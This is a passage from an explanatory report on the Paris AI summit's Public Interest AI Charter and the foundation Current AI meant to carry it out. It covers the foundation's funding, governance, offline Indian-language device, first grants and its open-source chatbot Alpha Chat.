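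Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi also didn't credit the Charter in the joint statement from Macron's visit to India that week. The statement's paragraph on the AI summit, published on the Indian prime minister's website (PMIndia, 2026), refers instead to the two countries' own declaration on AI. The leaders did commit themselves to AI that serves the "public interest" and to sharing AI resources more widely through openness. The leaders of two endorsing states therefore still supported ideas found in the Charter.

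The New Delhi declaration had far more support than the Charter, with 92 endorsers: 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The United States, Britain and China all joined, as did every endorser of the Charter except Nigeria. But they promised less than the Charter's endorsers had. They mostly "take note" of the summit's voluntary initiatives, a diplomatic phrase that implies neither approval nor disapproval. The ten states in Paris had used the word "commit" and set themselves a date. Their stronger wording may have kept other states away, but so may the Charter's link to a new fund seeking contributions.

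Digital Policy Alert's entry lists no endorsers beyond the original ten. A government that later came to support the charter would have little reason to add its name, because the text has no procedure for joining and the government could approach Current AI directly.

Switzerland may be able to bring the Charter back by hosting a future summit, since the host has a good deal of influence over the agenda. France, for example, gave public interest AI its own track. At Bletchley Park in 2023 and again in Paris, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti expressed interest in hosting, according to BAKOM, which has since prepared a paper on holding a summit in 2027. The series has no formal process for choosing a host.

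## Current AI, the body meant to carry the Charter out

Current AI began with commitments of $400 million, and its founders hoped to raise a total of $2.5 billion over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI*. The seven core partners are MacArthur, the French government, Google, Salesforce, the Ford Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic network. Current AI also had five "supporters", including Hugging Face and the Japanese company Sakana AI. Kahn took the label to mean that they had committed less money, but Current AI did not break down the commitments at the launch.

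France pledged either €100 million, according to The Next Web's *A $400M nonprofit backed by France and DeepMind* (July 2026), or $100 million, according to other reports. Euros are more likely, since the French government budgets in them. Euronews' *Here's what has been announced at the AI Action Summit* (2025) converted the full $400 million to €387 million, and at that rate €100 million was worth about $103 million. Either way, France promised about a quarter of the total. The French Foreign Ministry also seems to have mixed up the currencies, since it gave the total as €400 million. There seems to be no public figure for how much France has paid in.

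Kahn called the $400 million an "endowment", which usually means capital that an institution invests so it can spend the income. A 4% return would give Current AI $16 million a year. The Next Web described the money as "commitments", which are promises that backers can pay in stages. If Current AI spent the whole sum over five years, it would spend an average of $80 million a year.

Fundraising has been slow since the launch. In July 2025 Current AI said it had "over $400 million" in backing, and The Next Web reported a similar figure a year later. Current AI still needs about $2.1 billion to reach its target by early 2030. The wording of the target has also loosened, from "raise" to "mobilise", a word that development agencies often use to include money that others spend alongside their own.

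### From principles to a strategy

Current AI announced that it would work in three areas: data, openness and accountability. Openness and accountability come directly from the Charter, and making data a separate area fits the endorsers' claim that data is the main bottleneck. Compute is not one of the three areas, although the Charter promised access to it and Macron said at the launch that Current AI would provide it.

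Current AI weakened participation the most. The Charter's endorsers had treated it as a prerequisite, but Current AI reduced it to "public engagement", one of three items under accountability. MacArthur's version has "public oversight" instead, which is stronger because it implies that outsiders can check an organisation's work and demand changes, though the foundation may simply have preferred the phrase. The headings also don't determine how Current AI runs its projects. A data project, for example, can involve the people whose data it uses.

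Ayah Bdeir, who became chief executive in January 2026, has reorganised the work. In Graham's *Open Source Is Mischief*, an interview from mid-2026, she describes a strategy of "fund, build, bridge". Current AI gives grants to people who make public interest technology, builds some with partners, and connects these efforts so that they become a movement. Its mission is now to put together a complete public interest "stack", all the layers of an AI system from hardware to applications.

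This is a bigger job than Kahn described at the launch, when Current AI was going to be a grant-making foundation. Martin Tisné, its founder, also argued for a global stack in *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI* (2026), published by the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a French think tank. "Non Aligned" is a Cold War term for states that joined neither bloc.

"You have to sell the medicine with the sugar," Bdeir says of pitching this to governments, and at present the sugar is sovereignty. Many governments fear that political decisions in Washington will disrupt the American technology they depend on, so they may pay for openness as insurance even if they care little about its other benefits.

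That would probably persuade a finance ministry more than anything in the Charter. But a government can be independent of American companies and still treat its own citizens badly. The Dutch government had its own fraud-detection system, SyRI, which a court stopped in 2020, and national control did not protect the people whose data it searched.

### Who decides

France appears to have been the only state on the interim committee that ran Current AI from May 2025. Bdeir started eleven months after the launch. She had led AI strategy at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, and founded littleBits, which made electronic building blocks for children.

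Current AI now seems to have a permanent board, since the Groupe d'études géopolitiques describes Tisné as its chair. It is unclear who else sits on it. Tisné also ran the summit track that produced Current AI, founded the organisation, and is chief executive of AI Collaborative, one of its core partners and funders. Founders and donors often sit on the boards of young non-profits, and Current AI might have struggled to start without someone in his position. Still, a body that promotes accountability ought to publish how it handles such overlapping roles.

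The think tank calls Current AI an "association", while Kahn and the French Foreign Ministry called it a foundation. In French law, a foundation is money or other property that donors have irrevocably given to a public purpose. An association is a group of members, who normally meet in a general assembly and have whatever powers its statutes give them. If Current AI is an association, the endorsing states could have real influence as members, but it isn't clear that they belong to it. Being a country partner does not in itself seem to give a state a vote, and Morocco was still waiting for the first general assembly when it signed its agreement in July 2025.

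The endorsing states' most visible contributions have been technical. India's public language programme, Bhashini, helped build Current AI's first device, and Swiss public institutions developed the model inside its chatbot. These are the kinds of contributions the ten states could have listed by their June 2025 deadline. But they don't show that the Charter had any effect. India was not a country partner, and anyone may use the Swiss model without permission.

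Bdeir describes Current AI as a technology company, a philanthropy and a government organisation at once, and admits that this makes it complicated to run. She adds that the speed of AI has helped because it forces governments to keep up, though Current AI's first year gives little sign of that.

### An offline device in 22 languages

Current AI and Bhashini presented a prototype of Suno Sutra at the AI summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. The pocket-sized device answers spoken questions in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. It runs several AI models locally, according to Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026).

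A voice assistant typically needs at least three components: a speech recogniser to turn the question into text, a language model to write an answer, and a speech synthesiser to read it aloud. A phone assistant can send the hard parts to a data centre, but an offline device has to run everything with its own memory and battery, so the models must be small. Mistakes also build up from one component to the next. If the recogniser mishears the name of a crop, the language model may give accurate advice about the wrong plant.

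Keeping everything on the device helps protect privacy, because a question about an illness or a debt never has to leave it. But it also makes the system harder to monitor and correct. If a model gives dangerous medical advice, the developers may not find out, and they can't fix every device at once, as a company can with an online service.

NewsX's *BHASHINI Launches VYOMA Challenge to Build Offline AI Solutions in Indian Languages* describes Suno Sutra as a "reference device", meaning a working design for others to copy and adapt rather than a retail product. The VYOMA challenge is a competition for start-ups, students, researchers and small businesses to do this. *Digital India BHASHINI Division, Current AI and Kalpa Impact launch VYOMA* lists better hardware, more efficient models and new uses among the possible projects.

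The device matches the Charter closely because it is small, open and local, and is meant for people whom commercial AI serves poorly. Whether it helps them depends on whether a manufacturer makes it cheaply and whether the answers are good enough in all 22 languages. Many Indians already own a smartphone that could run similar software, so the software may be more useful than the device.

### The first grants

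In June 2026, sixteen months after its launch, Current AI awarded its first grants, which totalled $3.2 million, or 0.8% of the $400 million. The four recipients were Masakhane, which works on African languages; the Institute for Worldmaking; Portal sem Porteiras, a Brazilian group; and the African Internet Rights Alliance, a coalition of digital rights organisations. The Next Web places the four in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. Of the three countries, only Kenya endorsed the Charter.

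Bdeir traces her interest in cultural projects to the time she asked an image generator for a picture of an iftar, the meal that ends a day's fast in Ramadan. The picture showed tiny portions, orange hummus and no water. After a day of investigating, she concluded that many pictures of the Arab world in the training data reflected how Westerners had imagined it. She later set up a grant programme called Culture Preservation at Current AI.

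#### How a language project works

The grants support datasets for more than 50 African languages, which is Masakhane's field. HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative* (2026) describes a programme with a similar aim that Masakhane's African languages hub had opened in January. The hub passes money on to African non-profits, social enterprises and research institutions to build datasets combining images, text and speech for 40 languages, and to test how well AI works in everyday African settings as well as in laboratories.

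To build a speech dataset, a team records many people talking, and other speakers of the language transcribe the recordings and check each other's work. The team sets aside all the recordings of some speakers for testing. Training on the rest adjusts the model's weights to bring its transcripts closer to the human ones. If the same voices appeared in both sets, the model could score well on the test by fitting those particular voices.

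The usual measure is the word error rate:

(wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose a model transcribes "I will see you" as "she will see you". One word in four is wrong, so the error rate is 25%. In Swahili the sentence is a single word, *nitakuona*. If the model writes *atakuona*, "he or she will see you", it has made the same mistake, but the error rate is 100%. Scores from different languages are therefore hard to compare, and a benchmark designed for English can be misleading. Someone who knows the language has to decide which errors matter.

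Testing outside the laboratory also matters because a model trained on clear recordings from a quiet room may fail in a market, on a bad phone line, or when people switch between Swahili and English mid-sentence, as they often do in Nairobi.

#### Who owns the data

Bdeir complains that large companies add languages to their models to reach new markets, whether or not the speakers have consented. For some Indigenous languages, missionaries' Bible translations became training data before the communities had consented.

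One of the grants pays for offline tools that keep Indigenous communities' data inside their territory in the Amazon. This gives the communities control over the data, but researchers elsewhere can't download it. An open dataset gives up that control, because anyone can use it, including Google, which has far more compute to exploit it than the people who made the recordings.

The Charter leaves that choice open. According to The Next Web, Bdeir admits that none of the grantees has fully solved ownership, but thinks it is valuable that they are building the question into their projects. That is reasonable for a first round of grants. Current AI will need a firmer answer before it funds work with health records, since a patient can't take back data that has already spread.

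#### Is it too little, too late?

Current AI had awarded $3.2 million in grants after sixteen months, though it needs to spend $80 million a year to use up its money in five years. The comparison is a little unfair, because it had no permanent chief executive for most of that time and grants aren't its only spending. It must also have spent something on Suno Sutra. But governments and foundations had presented the project in Paris as urgent, and Tisné had spoken of a "critical window" for shaping AI.

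When TechCrunch asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, Bdeir replied that size isn't always what counts, and called judging a project by it "the Big Tech paradigm". She has a point about the grants themselves. They average $800,000, which can pay for a lot of recording and transcription, and an offline tool for a few villages in the Amazon can succeed without reaching a million users.

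Her answer works less well for Current AI as a whole. She wants a public alternative that is "available to anyone, for free", like the World Wide Web. That goal depends on scale, as does the $2.5 billion target. Even the full $400 million was only about 0.4% of the €109 billion of investment in France that Macron promoted at the summit.

Demand for more funding is also high. Masakhane's hub runs another programme, LINGUA Africa, with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and Google's charity, Google.org, which offered grants of up to $250,000. Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026) reports that more than 800 applicants from 64 countries competed and 26 won. If every winner received the maximum, the programme would hand out $6.5 million, about twice Current AI's first round. Many of the losing applications were no doubt weak, but probably more than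 3% of all applicants deserved funding.

### Alpha Chat

In July 2026, Current AI launched Alpha Chat, an experimental open-source chatbot, in Geneva. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks, each contributing a part such as safety tools or computing power. The chatbot is the first milestone of a twelve-month project called AI Potluck.

The language model is Apertus, which two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Its developers have published the training data and methods as well as the weights, which makes it far more open than most models described as open. They trained it on data from over 1,000 languages. EPFL first described this as "fluency" in those languages but later changed the word to "capability", according to an editor's note in Meyer and Anchisi's *A language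 model built for the public good*. The correction was sensible, since a model can learn something about a language from a few thousand sentences without being able to hold a conversation in it.

When someone sends a message to a chatbot, the application around the model usually adds standing instructions and the earlier conversation. The model then writes its answer a fragment at a time, calculating how likely each possible fragment is to come next. The application may also use other tools, for instance to look something up or block a harmful reply. Most commercial chatbots show users only part of this process. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* describes Alpha Chat's "transparent view", which displays every tool as it runs.

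The view shows which parts of the system contributed to an answer, but not why the model chose one word over another, because that depends on billions of weights that nobody can read directly. The published training data helps a little. If Apertus repeats a false claim about a medicine, a researcher can search the data for that claim, which outsiders can't do with most commercial models.

Other features reflect the absence of investors. Alpha Chat doesn't present itself as a person and isn't designed to keep people talking. Users can see how much time and energy they have used and delete all their data with one click. A company that earns money from advertising or subscriptions has less reason to show customers how long they have been online.

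Running the chatbot is a continuing expense. According to AIhub, Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. At the common two bytes per weight, the smaller version needs about 16 gigabytes of memory and the larger one about 140, far more than an ordinary laptop has. Partners supplied the computing power for the prototype, but a free service for millions of people would need a permanent source of money or compute.

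Quality may be a bigger problem. Current AI chose Apertus after an independent evaluation of open models' data origins, openness, governance and multilingual ability. Only the last of these concerns how well a model answers. These are good criteria for showing that a public alternative can exist, but most people choose a chatbot because it is useful. Bdeir's remark about medicine and sugar applies here, since Alpha Chat so far offers mostly medicine. Its quick assembly does show that there are enough good open components for a small group to build a working product, though keeping that product safe and up to date for years will be harder.

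### An alternative that Google helps to fund

Current AI has also agreed with Sakana AI to build a shared open stack for Japanese and for communities in the global South that the big models serve poorly. Japan did not endorse the Charter, so the project now extends beyond the ten states that did. Sakana has supported Current AI since the launch, and its chief operating officer, Ren Ito, was one of the business leaders who publicly backed it. The Next Web's report doesn't make clear whether either side pays the other. If Current AI does pay Sakana, it is funding one of its own backers and should explain how it chose the company.

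The more serious conflict of interest concerns Google and Salesforce. The Charter's endorsers wanted an alternative to market concentration, and Google is one of the companies that dominate the market. Bdeir replies that the backers are "not investors, they're funders", who expect no financial return, so nobody can force Current AI to make a profit. But a funder can still influence Current AI by declining to renew its support, and staff who know this may avoid projects that would annoy the funder, even if nobody asks them to.

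So far there is little sign that this has happened. Current AI built its chatbot on a Swiss public model rather than on Gemma, Google's open models. Its grants also cover tools for auditing AI systems, presumably the African Internet Rights Alliance's part of the work, and auditors may well use them on Google's products. But outsiders can't judge how dependent Current AI is on Google and Salesforce, because it hasn't published how much the two companies promised.

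Refusing Google's money would not have kept Google out of African language AI, because Google.org already funds Masakhane's hub through LINGUA Africa. An African language project that wants to avoid large technology companies therefore has few other funders. A fund with enough public money could give such projects an alternative. At present, France is the only government whose contribution to Current AI has a published figure.
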